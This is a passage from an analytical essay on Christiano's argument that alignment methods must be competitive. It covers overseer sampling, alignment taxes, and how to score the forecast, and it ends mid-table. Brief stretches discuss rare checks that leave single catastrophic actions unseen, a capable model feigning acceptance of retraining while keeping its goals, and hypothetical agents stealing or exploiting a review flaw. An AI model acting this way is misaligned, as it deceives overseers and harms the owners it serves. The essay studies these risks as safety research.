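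The drawback is that the reward is noisy. Its variance, a measure of how widely it scatters, is (A − R)² × (1 − e)/e. This is about 1,000 times (A − R)² when the overseer checks one trial in 1,000, and about 10,000 times when it checks one in 10,000. In the example, the standard deviation is about 3.2, more than four times the average reward. The AI would need roughly 100,000 trials for the average to settle to within about 0.01 of the right value, and the overseer would judge about 100 of them. If the overseer checked a tenth as often, the AI would need ten times as many trials for the same precision, so the overseer would still judge about 100. Checking less often therefore saves money only if the AI was going to run that many trials anyway.

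The more closely the score R matches A, the fewer judgements the overseer has to make. If R differed from A by 0.01 instead of 0.1, one judgement would give as much precision as 100 did before. Christiano therefore suggested training a separate model to predict A from R and any other available information, and using its prediction in place of R. He thought e could then be about as small as the model's typical error. If that error were 0.001, the overseer could check one trial in 1,000, and the corrections would usually be around 1 instead of 100.

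He argued that the difficulty of this prediction depends on what the overseer will approve of, not on the difficulty of the task. If so, the overhead needn't grow as the AI takes on harder work. This seems optimistic for a task such as planning a city, where the overseer's approval depends on consequences that are hard to predict.

The AI is safe to run without an overseer only if its best estimate of the score the overseer would give each action matches its best estimate of how good the action really is. These estimates differ if the AI predicts a harmful side effect that the overseer would miss, which is why Christiano gave the overseer so much time and help.

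Christiano also saw a way to make inefficient methods useful. If researchers could build an aligned system that was only 10% as efficient as its unaligned counterpart, they could use it as the overseer. It would add just 1% to the cost of training if each check cost ten times as much as a trial and only one trial in 1,000 was checked. Christiano doubted that society could handle a tenfold gap, but it could easily absorb a 1% increase.

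If the overseer checks a random one in 1,000 actions, the average reward may be exactly right, but people aren't protected against a disaster that needs to happen only once. Any particular action has a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping the overseer's notice, and a huge penalty afterwards doesn't undo the damage. Christiano acknowledged that the need to handle adversarial errors limits how rarely the overseer can check. He thought minimal overhead was a realistic goal but "certainly not obvious".

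### The disagreement with MIRI

Under this constraint, alignment researchers have to work with whatever technology makes AI powerful, even if no one understands it well. Several leading researchers at MIRI preferred instead to develop AI from clear principles. Jessica Taylor, who worked there, described the intuitions she thought lay behind each approach.

She described MIRI's worry that researchers hide their confusion inside components they don't understand. For example, they might train a neural network to predict which mathematical statements are true without learning how to reason about mathematics under uncertainty. If researchers first worked out an idealized procedure for intelligent thought, they could build an AI that approximated it and explain why the AI did what it did.

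Christiano's side argues that alignment researchers are a small percentage of AI researchers, so they probably won't invent a separate and more powerful kind of AI. They need a way to turn other people's inventions into aligned systems. Taylor stated the resulting rule, which is that if an unaligned system is competent for some reason, researchers should either build an aligned system that is competent for the same reason or find out what prevents it. Suppose the unaligned system works because gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network step by step, finds settings that score well on a measure of competence. Researchers should then look for an aligned system in which gradient descent finds settings that score well on both competence and alignment.

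Taylor was somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach. She thought that if it failed, it would probably be because it was too general, since finding one good AI system may be far easier than finding a way to align any system that someone else might build. Even then, she expected the attempt to identify an obstacle that could be stated clearly and would be useful to know about.

She traced this expectation to Christiano's experience that technical problems are nearly always either tractable or impossible for a good reason. In statistical learning, for example, a model can come with guarantees if new data resemble the data it trained on. If the two are recognizably different, nobody can tell from the training data which models will still work, however clever the method.

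### Whether anyone would learn from failure

Wei Dai, commenting on Taylor's account, doubted that alignment would produce an obstacle of this kind. He thought efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible designs, so nobody could find a fundamental reason why they can't exist. He expected them to take much more time and money to build than unaligned ones, for many "messy" reasons. A proof that some approach fails would cover only a tiny part of the possible designs.

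A commenter on *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, writing after the post was republished in January 2019, raised the related objection that even if the requirements are impossible to meet, this may be very hard to know. Researchers might spend several years trying to build an AI whose robustness they could establish, without succeeding or discovering why they failed. Meanwhile, ordinary AI systems might turn out to be robust enough that they never fail catastrophically, which would make most of the researchers' work useless. The commenter was somewhat hesitant about this view, because the kind of conceptual thinking that finds fundamental obstacles has occasionally been very important.

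Christiano's earlier advice partly answers this. *A possible stance for AI control research* recommended starting with easier versions of the goal on existing systems, then gradually adopting more pessimistic assumptions. Researchers who worked in that order would have something usable long before they reached the hardest version, but they still wouldn't know when to stop. In the post on cheap control, Christiano allowed that he might one day find the ambitious goal "too hard to be worth focusing on". That would be a judgement about effort, and it wouldn't provide the detailed understanding of an obstacle that he hoped to get from a failed search.

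### Whether aligned systems have to be more complex

Dai also thought that Christiano underestimated the competitive disadvantage of alignment itself. Human values are complicated, so an AI that serves them will probably be more complex than one with a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. That complexity makes it harder to design, write, maintain and secure. If a human controls the AI, attackers can try to manipulate that person. Each new version of the AI could also lose values that nobody has fully written down.

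Another participant in the discussion tested this with a deliberately crude design. The AI would put some people in a secure shelter, acquire as much power as possible, and after 100 years ask them what to do next. It would need no theory of human values, and the participant asked whether it would be much less efficient than a paperclip maximizer. The design was not a serious plan, because only the people in the shelter would survive.

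Dai replied that rival AIs would attack the shelter, perhaps by sending its inhabitants manipulative messages, and that attack is generally easier than defence. He also expected AIs to gain efficiency by merging, which would disadvantage any AI that couldn't work out how to merge without betraying the people it served. The participants argued about how hard such protection would be but didn't settle the question.

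Whether Dai's costs defeat the design constraint depends on how they grow. Human values don't become more complicated when a developer buys more computers, so the cost of learning them could be large but fixed, which would meet even the additive standard. But developers have to pay for security and maintenance again with every new version. If those costs rise in proportion to other costs, alignment will take a constant share of the total and fail the 2017 criterion.

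### Whether competitive methods create the danger they remove

Kokotajlo conjectured that the best AI systems would come from the best algorithms, trained towards the best objectives in the best environments, and that a system lacking any of these would be much less competitive. He saw two ways to use debate, an alignment method in which AIs argue before a human judge.

Developers could train an AI from scratch to win debates, but it wouldn't be competitive because its training would leave out the objectives and environments that produce the most capable systems, such as a large and varied collection of video games. They could instead train the most capable AI possible and then retrain it to debate. But that AI might already have goals of its own and might pretend to accept the new training while keeping them. Kokotajlo concluded that competitive methods would have to create misaligned systems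 deliberately and then hope to align them.

Some commenters replied that learning to predict text might produce all the high-level thinking people want from an early advanced AI, in which case developers could train on text without first creating an agent that pursues its own goals. Kokotajlo moderated his claim in response, agreeing that the dilemma wouldn't arise if the most advanced AI systems weren't agents. But he doubted that training AI to predict text would reliably avoid producing agents.

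Another commenter rejected the choice between training from scratch and retraining, and said developers could train an agent and a question-answerer together. Each update would improve both, so the question-answerer would always know whatever the agent knew, and people could use its answers to detect bad behaviour. A sceptic asked whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, would have been nearly as good if it had also had to learn to answer questions. The commenter replied that this was an empirical matter, which depended on whether a program that plays and answers questions could be only slightly larger than one that just plays, and whether joint training could find it with only slightly more effort. The commenter thought it reasonably likely that such a program exists, and that joint training could probably find it.

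Kokotajlo apparently wrote in a later update that language models trained only to predict text had probably turned out not to be agents in practice, and that the original doubts had been too strong. This is decent evidence against the dilemma as he first posed it. It is weaker evidence about current systems, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train text-predicting models further to carry out long tasks. If a model develops goals of its own during that later training, developers again have to correct a capable agent after they have made it.

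### Whether a solution has to be competitive

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), says people solve the problem if they build superintelligent AI agents, avoid losing control to AI, and can safely get the main benefits of such agents. This definition doesn't include Christiano's standard. Nor does it require what Carlsmith calls "fully competitive safety", in which a careful developer can keep up with even extremely incautious rivals all the way to the most powerful AI possible. He thinks it is enough for safety to be "adequately competitive", meaning that it burdens developers little enough, given the rivals who actually exist, that nobody loses control.

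His earlier *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* suggests that this might allow for AIs that run 10% slower, or for some delays. How much is acceptable depends on the competition. A six-month delay may do no harm if the only serious rival is two years behind, but it could be disastrous if the rival is two weeks behind.

Carlsmith also argued that almost every developer has a reason to avoid losing control of its own AI. A careless rival might become more careful if it learned more about the danger or someone shared a safety method with it. And he didn't think people today had to find methods that would work for the most powerful AI possible, because the first safe superintelligent systems could help with later ones.

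Carlsmith's definition is a more reasonable account of success than a demand for almost no extra cost, but it is harder to use as a guide for research. A researcher choosing a project years in advance doesn't know who the rivals will be or how far behind they will be, so deciding that a method is competitive enough requires the sort of guess that Christiano wanted researchers to avoid. The definition would also count the problem as solved if one developer gained safe access to superintelligence but had too little power to stop more reckless developers from losing control of theirs.

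## How the two readings depend on each other and where they separate

The grammar of "alignment must be competitive" doesn't settle whether the claim is a forecast or a rule for research. In *Norms Language and Truth*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright observed that "You will be leaving the room" can be a prediction or an order. He thought "must" typically expresses that one thing is necessary for another, while "ought" can express either such a necessity or a norm.

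### Where the mistake lies

John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), explained the difference between the two uses with an example adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man takes his wife's shopping list to the supermarket, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. Both lists include bacon, but the man has bought pork chops instead. The detective can correct his mistake by crossing out "bacon" and writing "pork chops", but the shopper can't correct his own mistake by changing the shopping list. Searle called this a difference in direction of fit, because the detective's list is supposed to match the world, while the shopper is supposed to make the world match his list.

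Christiano's forecast will have been wrong if developers with close rivals are still paying ten times as much for aligned AI many years from now. His design constraint is advice to researchers about which methods to work on. If most alignment researchers spend those years on methods that multiply costs by ten, they will have ignored that advice, but they won't have shown that it was bad.

Christiano also made the forecast about developers but gave the advice to researchers. A company that abandons an expensive safety method therefore isn't disobeying the advice, and a researcher who works on such a method doesn't contradict the forecast.

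Companies' statements about their own plans are easy to confuse with forecasts. Anscombe held that when people say what they will do, and it makes sense to ask them for their reasons, they are expressing an intention and not merely making a prediction, as Michael Thompson explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998). Suppose a chief executive says, "We will test every model before we release it," and the company later skips the tests. The company has failed to do what it intended, while an outside analyst who said it would test every model has made a false prediction. Skipping the tests may be evidence for Christiano's forecast, depending on why the company did it.

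People can still have good reasons to change a norm. In *On Norms In General*, the opening chapter of the same book, von Wright noted that when people break the law, the authorities first try to correct their behaviour, but sometimes change the law to suit what people can do. Christiano similarly wrote that he might give up his ambitious goal if it proved too hard. He would do so because researchers couldn't reach the goal, not because they had ignored it.

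### The forecast as a premise

Von Wright distinguished orders from technical norms, which concern the means to an end. His example was "If you want to make the hut habitable you ought to heat it". This presupposes that the hut won't be habitable without heating, which is true or false whether or not anyone wants to live there. Someone who wants to live there can combine that wish with the need for heating and conclude that they ought to heat the hut. Von Wright called this a practical inference.

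Christiano's argument from competition has the same form. In his 2017 slides, Christiano began with a wish to produce aligned versions of whatever AI systems actually work, and then described the incentive to skimp on alignment if researchers fail. Written out in von Wright's manner, the argument is:

1. Researchers want developers to use aligned AI.
2. Unless aligned AI costs almost nothing extra, developers won't use it.
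3. Therefore, researchers ought to look for aligned AI that costs almost nothing extra.

The forecast is the factual premise of the argument for the rule, though this version is cruder than anything Christiano believed. If the forecast is false, the rule loses this support. So researchers can't refute the rule by ignoring it, but developers can undermine one argument for it by accepting large disadvantages for the sake of alignment when nothing protects them from their rivals.

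Philosophers disagree about whether the advice itself would then be false. Von Wright wrote that the relation of technical norms to truth was "not clear to me". According to *Practical Inference* (Zwart, Franssen and Kroes, 2018), Ilkka Niiniluoto held that "if you want to make the hut habitable, you must heat it" is true exactly when heating is necessary to make it habitable.

By that test, the advice about competitive alignment is in trouble even if Christiano's forecast is right, because he left room for another means. The simplest analysis that Zwart and colleagues consider uses a widely accepted principle of deontic logic, the logic of obligation:

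□(A → B) → (OA → OB)

If one thing cannot be the case without another, and the first ought to be the case, then the second ought to be the case too. Christiano's forecast is roughly that developers will use aligned AI only if it is competitive or they coordinate. If developers ought to use aligned AI, it follows that it ought to be the case that aligned AI is competitive or developers coordinate. It does not follow that aligned AI ought to be competitive, unless we also assume that developers cannot coordinate. Zwart and colleagues consider this analysis too crude for practical reasoning because it leaves out action and change, but it is enough to show that the argument needs this assumption.

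Niiniluoto also allowed for technical norms in which the means isn't necessary and only makes the end more likely. This fits Christiano better, since in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* he measured the benefit of a technical improvement mostly by how much it raises the probability that society can handle the remaining gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, this probability is 1% when safe systems are 1% as efficient as unsafe ones, 5% when they are 10% as efficient, 75% at 90% efficiency and 85% at full efficiency. Going from 1% to 10% efficiency then adds 4 percentage points, going from 10% to 90% adds 70, and going from 90% to full efficiency adds 10.

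Christiano concluded that most of the benefit lay between 10% and 90%, and he didn't think researchers needed to focus on reaching 100%. That conclusion is natural if competition is the only reason to care about cost.

### Acceptable costs and the research aim

In *AI control on the cheap*, a post on the website Arbital about controlling AI with little overhead, Christiano wrote that he suspected it would be fine if aligned AI were "10% more expensive or maybe even twice as expensive", because society can coordinate to some extent and has other safeguards. He nevertheless told researchers to aim for no overhead.

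The table combines his guesses about what society can handle with that aim.

| Cost of aligned AI relative to unaligned AI | Could society handle it? | Does it meet the research aim? |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Yes | Yes |
| 10% more | Probably | No |
| Twice as much | Perhaps | No |
| Ten times as much | Probably not | No |

The forecast and the advice separate in the two middle rows. If a method makes AI 50% more expensive, Christiano's forecast gives little reason to expect developers to abandon it, but a researcher who follows his advice will keep looking for a cheaper method.

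The reason for the stricter aim is the argument from honesty, that researchers fool themselves less easily when they hold their methods to a strict standard. In the Arbital post, Christiano called his view a mirror image of one held by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky argued that researchers should at least think about how to build an AI that pursues human values on its own, even if building one would be a bad idea, because working on the hard problem reveals difficulties they would otherwise overlook. Christiano thought they should work out how to build a perfectly efficient aligned AI for the same reason, whether or not anyone needs one.

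This argument doesn't depend on there being rivals, so it can still hold if the forecast is false. Suppose only one company in the world can build advanced AI, and it will gladly pay 30% more for alignment. A researcher offers it a method with an estimated overhead of 30%, but the method rules out a training technique that later proves essential, and the real cost is thirty times that of unaligned AI. The company can't afford this, and it finds out when little time is left to develop an alternative. If the researcher had been aiming for no overhead, ruling out a technique would have counted against the method from the start.

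The argument does depend on the fact that some methods require more resources than anyone can or will provide. If developers could and would provide whatever a method required, underestimating those requirements would do little harm. But this premise is much weaker than the forecast, because nobody can use a method that needs more computers than exist, with or without competitors.

Christiano's later predictions were also about how much spending and delay developers would accept, not about what researchers should aim for. In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, he predicted that 5–50% of investment would go to alignment and that concern about the risks would delay AI by three to six months, or by one to two years in his median bad case. If half of all investment goes to alignment, developers spend twice what they would spend without it, which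 is about the largest cost he had called acceptable in the Arbital post. A method that permanently took half would still fail his 2017 criterion, under which alignment's share of the cost must fall towards zero.

### Four combinations

The forecast can be true or false and the advice sound or unsound, which gives four combinations. The advice is sound if researchers who follow it make AI safer than they would by pursuing some other aim. In the invented scenario for each combination, developers have close rivals and no law or agreement makes them all pay for safety.

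**The forecast is true and the advice is sound.** Suppose five companies employ people to review what their AI agents do, which triples the cost of running the agents. One company stops the reviews and cuts its prices, and within two years the other four have stopped too. Meanwhile, researchers trying to add no cost have found a way to train agents that makes the reviews unnecessary and adds 0.5% to the cost. All five companies adopt it. If the researchers had spent those years making the reviews slightly better, the companies would still have abandoned them.

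**The forecast is true and the advice is unsound.** The companies abandon the reviews, as before, but no cheap replacement is possible because someone has to spend about as much effort checking the AI's work as the AI spent doing it. Every method that works at least doubles the cost. The researchers look for a cheap method for ten years and neither find one nor learn why they can't. They would have done more good by working on coordination, for example by inventing ways for countries to verify that their rivals are carrying out the reviews. They could also have tried to reduce the cost from triple to double, which wouldn't have met Christiano's standard but would have made an agreement easier to reach.

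**The forecast is false and the advice is sound.** Suppose several AI agents have stolen from their owners, and customers now refuse to buy unreviewed agents at any price. Companies that skimp on reviews can't sell their products, so careful companies can keep paying triple without losing ground. But as agents take on projects that last for months, the reviews multiply costs by 1,000 instead of three, and no company can afford them. Researchers who never accepted the original overhead have a cheaper method ready.

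**The forecast is false and the advice is unsound.** Customers insist on reviews, as before, but this time a reviewed agent continues to cost three times as much as an unreviewed one. The reviews work well except for one flaw, which a few researchers could fix in a year. Nobody fixes it, because the best researchers think a method with such a large overhead is not worth pursuing. They are still looking for a method that adds no cost when an agent exploits the flaw and causes a disaster.

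The advice fails for different reasons in the two scenarios where it is unsound. In the first, no cheap method is possible, so researchers search for one in vain. In the second, customers will pay for reviews that work. A cheap method may well exist, but researchers looking for it neglect one that was already adequate. Carlsmith's more lenient standard would have served them better in this second scenario, because they could see how much developers were willing to pay.

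Christiano's advice might have been reasonable when he gave it in 2017, even if it turns out to be unsound. Nobody could know then whether competitive alignment methods were possible, and he thought there was a significant chance that they were.

### A leader who can afford a tenfold cost

Customers who insist on safety make the forecast false in two of the scenarios. The forecast already makes an exception for a developer with a long lead. If such a developer pays a tenfold cost, that doesn't make Christiano's forecast right or wrong, but competition is no longer a reason to aim for almost no cost.

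Christiano's example of a developer who has time to take ten weeks instead of one comes from "Foom", a postscript to *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. "Foom" is a nickname for an extremely rapid increase in AI's abilities.

Whether the leader can use the safe version and still finish first depends on its lead and on how long the unsafe version would take. Suppose the unsafe version takes D weeks and the nearest rival, which will use it, starts L weeks later. A safe version that is e times as efficient takes D/e weeks, so the leader finishes first if D/e is less than D + L, which means e must be greater than D/(D + L). The table gives this threshold for a lead of 12 weeks.

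| Time the unsafe version would take | Minimum efficiency of the safe version | Largest affordable cost, relative to the unsafe version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.7% | 13 times |
| 1 year | 81% | 1.23 times |
| 10 years | 98% | 1.02 times |

A developer with a 12-week lead can take thirteen times as long as its competitors without falling behind if the decisive period lasts a week, but only about 2% longer if it lasts ten years. So the exception applies only if AI develops so fast that the decisive period is much shorter than the lead.

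Christiano thought that people who expect such fast development should be more interested in raising the efficiency of safe systems from 0.001% to 10%, since 10% may be all they need. This is nearly the opposite of his usual advice, which is that most of the benefit comes from raising efficiency above 10%. He added that they were probably working on somewhat different safety problems, and he suspected that they were more pessimistic overall.

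The argument from honesty still applies to the leader to some extent, because the leader can tolerate a large slowdown but needs to know roughly how large it will be. If researchers estimate that a method is 10% as efficient and it turns out to be 0.1% as efficient, the ten weeks become 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years.

### Two bad inferences

When developers abandon an uncompetitive safety method, that alone doesn't show that Christiano was right to tell researchers to look for competitive ones. Developers would also abandon uncompetitive methods if competitive ones were impossible. To defend the advice, one also needs evidence that competitive methods can be found, or that the search for them has produced something more useful than other research would have.

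Conversely, developers' willingness to pay for safety doesn't show that the advice was wrong. If the cost was 20%, they did roughly what Christiano expected, so his forecast hasn't failed. If they paid ten times as much for years while rivals tried to exploit the disadvantage, that is strong evidence against the forecast. But researchers may still be bad at estimating costs, and a strict standard may be the best protection against wishful thinking.

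Neither observation is completely irrelevant to the advice, since the forecast is a premise in one of the arguments for it. Suppose someone assigns these invented probabilities to the four combinations:

| | Advice sound | Advice unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast true | 35% | 15% |
| Forecast false | 25% | 25% |

This person initially thinks the advice has a 60% probability of being sound. Learning that the forecast is true would raise that to 35/50, or 70%, and learning that it is false would lower it to 50%. Even conclusive evidence about the forecast would therefore move their opinion of the advice by only 10 percentage points. Such evidence is also rare, partly because if researchers follow the advice successfully, developers have no costly method to abandon.

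## What it takes to score the forecast

The prediction that developers will abandon costly safety methods unless they coordinate is too vague to score. It doesn't specify how costly a method must be, how soon developers must abandon it, or what counts as coordination, so two people could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether the prediction came true.

Someone has to add many specifics to the forecast before it can be scored, as this invented question shows. Company A employs people to review everything its AI agents do, which makes the agents ten times as expensive to run as its closest rival's unreviewed agents. Will Company A stop the reviews, or cut them by at least half, before the end of 2028, if no law or agreement forces the rival to review its agents too? In January 2029, a judge could answer yes or no, or void the question if such a law or agreement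 had appeared.

The same details matter for events that have already happened. A scorer needs to ask:

1. Which prediction does the event test: that some developers will skimp, that they will displace the others, that everyone will copy them, or that society will cope?
2. What is the safety method, and what danger should it prevent?
3. How much more does the aligned system cost than the benchmark system, and on what measure?
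4. Whose decision counts?
5. What counts as abandonment, and how can anyone tell that cost was the reason?
6. What is the deadline?
7. Did any arrangement make rivals bear the same cost, or stop them from exploiting it?
8. What would someone have expected who knew only how businesses ordinarily behave?

Choosing a different prediction to score can reverse the verdict. If Company A keeps its reviews and goes bankrupt, its careless rival has displaced it even though Company A abandoned nothing. Christiano's 2017 slides described an incentive to "skimp", which is a weaker claim than either prediction because the incentive could exist even if every developer resisted it.

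The kind of safety matters when scoring the forecast, because companies do many things in the name of safety. Stephen Casper, in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, quotes Christiano's worry that companies will use alignment to train "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", and that people who find these frustrating will turn against alignment itself. A company that lets its chatbot tell ruder jokes to win back customers has relaxed a rule, but this is poor evidence about what it would do with methods for keeping control of powerful AI.

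### Measuring the cost

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) divided the burden of alignment into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes. Leike was then an alignment researcher at OpenAI and took many of his examples from InstructGPT, a version of the company's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

A performance tax is a loss of ability. The first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of translation and question answering, though OpenAI mostly removed the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the later training. Leike proposed measuring such losses by the extra computation an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. For example, if the aligned model always has to produce two answers and pick the better one to keep up, the tax is 100%.

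These percentages are easy to get wrong. Leike put the tax at 40% for a model that needs four attempts at 10% of its tasks, but by his own definition it is 30%, because the unaligned model would also make one attempt at each of those tasks, so only three of the four are extra.

Development taxes include researchers' time, computation, and pay for the people who judge the model's answers. Leike's rough guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost didn't depend on the model's size, so if it was 10% for GPT-3, the same work would be 1% for a model that cost ten times as much. Christiano asked for this falling share in 2017. Leike added that companies probably spend more on aligning larger models in practice, because an expensive model justifies a larger team. We therefore can't tell from a company's alignment budget how much it had to spend.

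The time-to-deployment tax is the time a developer needs to make a newly pretrained model aligned enough to release. For GPT-3 this took about nine months. By the time Leike was writing, OpenAI could produce a pretty good model within three months because it could reuse much of its data and code.

How competitive InstructGPT was therefore depends on the measure. It cost a modest fraction of what GPT-3 cost to develop. Its performance tax was negative for most uses, since most customers preferred it to unaligned models of similar size. In one comparison, people even preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times as large, although Leike noted that this didn't account for legitimate requests that a model might refuse. But a nine-month delay is long in a close race. It's unclear how much the delay hurt OpenAI, because it was already selling GPT-3.

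Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had earlier distinguished competitiveness in performance, cost and date. A system is competitive in performance if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, in cost if it is about as cheap to build and run, and in date if developers can build it about as soon. He illustrated the differences by judging three alignment proposals, and called his judgements "mere hot takes".

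| Proposal | Performance | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning: train the most advanced AI to have human values | Very competitive | Fairly competitive | Not very competitive |
| Iterated distillation and amplification: train AI to imitate people, then make it more powerful while keeping it aligned | Less competitive | Less competitive | Fairly competitive |
| Impact regularization: design AI to avoid having large effects on the world | Depends on the competition | Competitive | Fairly competitive |

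Kokotajlo expected value learning to add little cost once it worked, but to arrive late because it would be hard to get right. If AI transformed the economy gradually, developers could wait for it. But if AI improved extremely fast, he thought, a project whose system was twice as capable and half as expensive as its rival's could still lose by finishing 100 days later. Whether an AI performs well enough also depends on the kind of competition. An AI that avoids large effects would make a poor adviser to a world leader in a struggle for power, but it might do well in the ordinary economy.

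One suggestion in the discussion under *three kinds of competitiveness* is that the kinds are "mildly anti-correlated", so a method that does well on one tends to do slightly worse on another. If so, anyone who chooses the measure after seeing what happened can call almost any abandoned method uncompetitive. If developers ignored value learning and amplification, for example, a scorer could say that the first was too slow and the second too expensive. A scorer should fix the measure before looking at the outcome or, for past events, use the one that developers were complaining about at the time.

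Leike and Kokotajlo also measure delay from different starting points. Suppose researchers need two years to invent a method, and a developer then needs one month to apply it to a finished model. Leike's time-to-deployment tax is one month, but the aligned system is about two years late by Kokotajlo's measure.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger asked whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a training procedure without completely giving up that lead. A procedure that delays the team by nine months passes this test if the team is a year ahead, but fails if it is six months ahead.

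Some large taxes don't test the forecast, because rivals can't exploit them. Leike pointed out that AI systems which do alignment research aren't competing for customers. If the research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a performance tax of 1,000% makes it eleven times as expensive, which is still only 11% of the cost of developing the model. A company could use such a system for years without contradicting Christiano's forecast.

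### Decisions, reasons and deadlines

Customers can abandon a safety method even if the developer doesn't. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with safety measures that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer such measures and gained more users. Leike cautioned that this was only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion for free, for example. Even if customers did choose those products because of the safety measures, their choice wouldn't show how OpenAI would respond.

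A company's written policy can differ from its practice. Company A's executives might keep promising to review every action while its engineers, under pressure to cut delays, approve thousands of actions without reading them. The practice matters more, but outsiders usually see only the policy. They may not notice when a company abandons a policy without announcing it, or they may read too much into a change of wording that didn't affect what the company does.

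For the forecast to count as correct, Company A must also stop its reviews because of their cost. It might stop them because they didn't catch anything. It might also replace its reviewers with software that catches just as many mistakes at a hundredth of the price, in which case it has found the sort of method Christiano wanted. The company's own explanation is useful but not conclusive, because blaming rivals sounds better than admitting it wanted the money.

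Christiano's texts set no deadline for abandonment, and the choice of deadline can decide the result. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of dropping a given measure for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as a change of management. The chance that it has dropped the measure is 19% after two years, 65% after ten and 96% after thirty, so with a long enough deadline the forecast will nearly always seem correct.

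The compounding arithmetic in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* gives a rough deadline for displacement. Even at its lower rate, a 30-fold gain per decade, unsafe investments with a tenfold advantage should grow from 1% of all resources to about 23% in ten years. If they kept that advantage for the whole decade without anyone intervening and still had only 2%, that would be strong evidence against the compounding argument.

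### When coordination voids the forecast

Christiano predicted what would happen without coordination. If developers do coordinate, his forecast is void, like a bet on a cancelled match, and counts neither for him nor against him. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, but a forecaster shouldn't get credit for that.

This gives defenders of the forecast an easy excuse. Christiano's examples of coordination range from international restrictions on unsafe AI to researchers informally favouring safe projects, and he acknowledged that there were no clear lines between them. Some researchers will always favour safe projects, so a defender could cite them to dismiss any unwelcome result. A defender could also argue backwards that because Company A kept its expensive reviews, something must have been protecting it, but the forecast can never fail if that reasoning is allowed.

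A better rule requires the scorer to identify the arrangement and show how it affected rivals, without using the outcome as evidence. A law requiring both companies to review their agents would qualify, but a joint statement that safety is important would not. A lead would qualify if it was longer than the delay the safety method caused.

Coordination can also be partial. Suppose reviews multiply Company A's costs by ten, and a new law requires its rival to carry out some reviews, which multiply the rival's costs by six. Company A's agents are now about 1.7 times as expensive as its rival's, down from ten times. The case still counts, but it now tests a cost gap of only 67%.

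Excluding void cases also makes the remaining ones less representative. Governments are most likely to step in when a danger is obvious, so the cases without coordination will tend to be those where the danger seemed remote. Developers may find it unusually easy to drop safety methods in those cases. Even if they drop three out of four, they might have dropped a smaller share of the methods that governments made compulsory if those had been voluntary.

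### Evidence that never appears

If researchers follow Christiano's advice successfully, they remove the cases that would test his forecast. The sociologist Robert Merton described a related effect in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), in which a public prediction can change the behaviour it concerns. One of his examples was Marx's prediction that wealth would become concentrated and the masses more miserable. Socialists spread this message, which encouraged workers to organize, and their organizations slowed the trend.

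How this affects Christiano's forecast depends on its wording. Suppose his warning leads researchers to invent an alignment method that adds 0.5% to costs, and every developer adopts it. The prediction "developers will deploy unaligned AI" then turns out to be false, partly because of the warning. The prediction "without coordination, developers will abandon any method that multiplies costs by ten" remains untested, because nobody has a reason to use such a method any more. The success of InstructGPT also doesn't show what developers would do with an expensive method, since customers mostly preferred the aligned model.

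Comparing methods with different costs could help score the forecast. If developers adopt most methods that add 1% to their costs, some that add 20% and hardly any that double them, the pattern fits the forecast, even though no one has tried a method that raises costs tenfold. But companies that want to save money would show a similar pattern even without rivals, so it isn't strong evidence that competition is the cause.

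The most expensive methods are the least likely to leave a record. Suppose a company considers 20 safety methods. It rejects 12 in meetings because they would at least double its costs, tries the other eight, and later drops two of those. Outsiders see it abandon two methods out of eight, or 25%. If they could also count the 12 it never adopted, the figure would be 14 out of 20, or 70%.

Published research can fill part of this gap, because researchers often propose methods and estimate how much computation those methods require. But companies may leave a published method unused because it doesn't work, because nobody has tested it on a large model, or because they have something better. A scorer who treated every unused proposal as an abandonment would count far too many abandonments.

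### What "a good chance" is worth

Christiano's "good chance" for a 10% gap and "pretty unlikely" for a tenfold one are hard to score, because people attach very different numbers to such words. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites reviews suggesting that each person uses a word like "likely" fairly consistently, but that one person may mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (2021) covered 24 studies in which people put numbers on such expressions. On average, "very likely" meant 84% and "rare" meant 10%, but the answers varied greatly between and within studies.

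Professional forecasters also disagree about what "likely" means. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took it to mean 50% or less. The lowest answer was that 8 slopes out of 100 would avalanche, possibly because even a 10% chance of an avalanche seems high to someone deciding whether to cross a slope. People writing about AI catastrophes could easily use "likely" in the same way.

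Some organizations define their probability terms numerically. The scales collected in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* include one from NATO, on which "likely" means 60–90%, and one from the European Food Safety Authority, on which it means 66–90%. Christiano used no such scale, but when he wrote of "a reasonable chance" in November 2016, he gave the number as only "more than 10%".

If "good chance" means somewhere between 60% and 85%, the forecast's score depends heavily on which number in that range is used. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The table also assumes that "pretty unlikely" means between 5% and 30%.

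| Christiano's phrase | Possible meaning | Brier score if society copes | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
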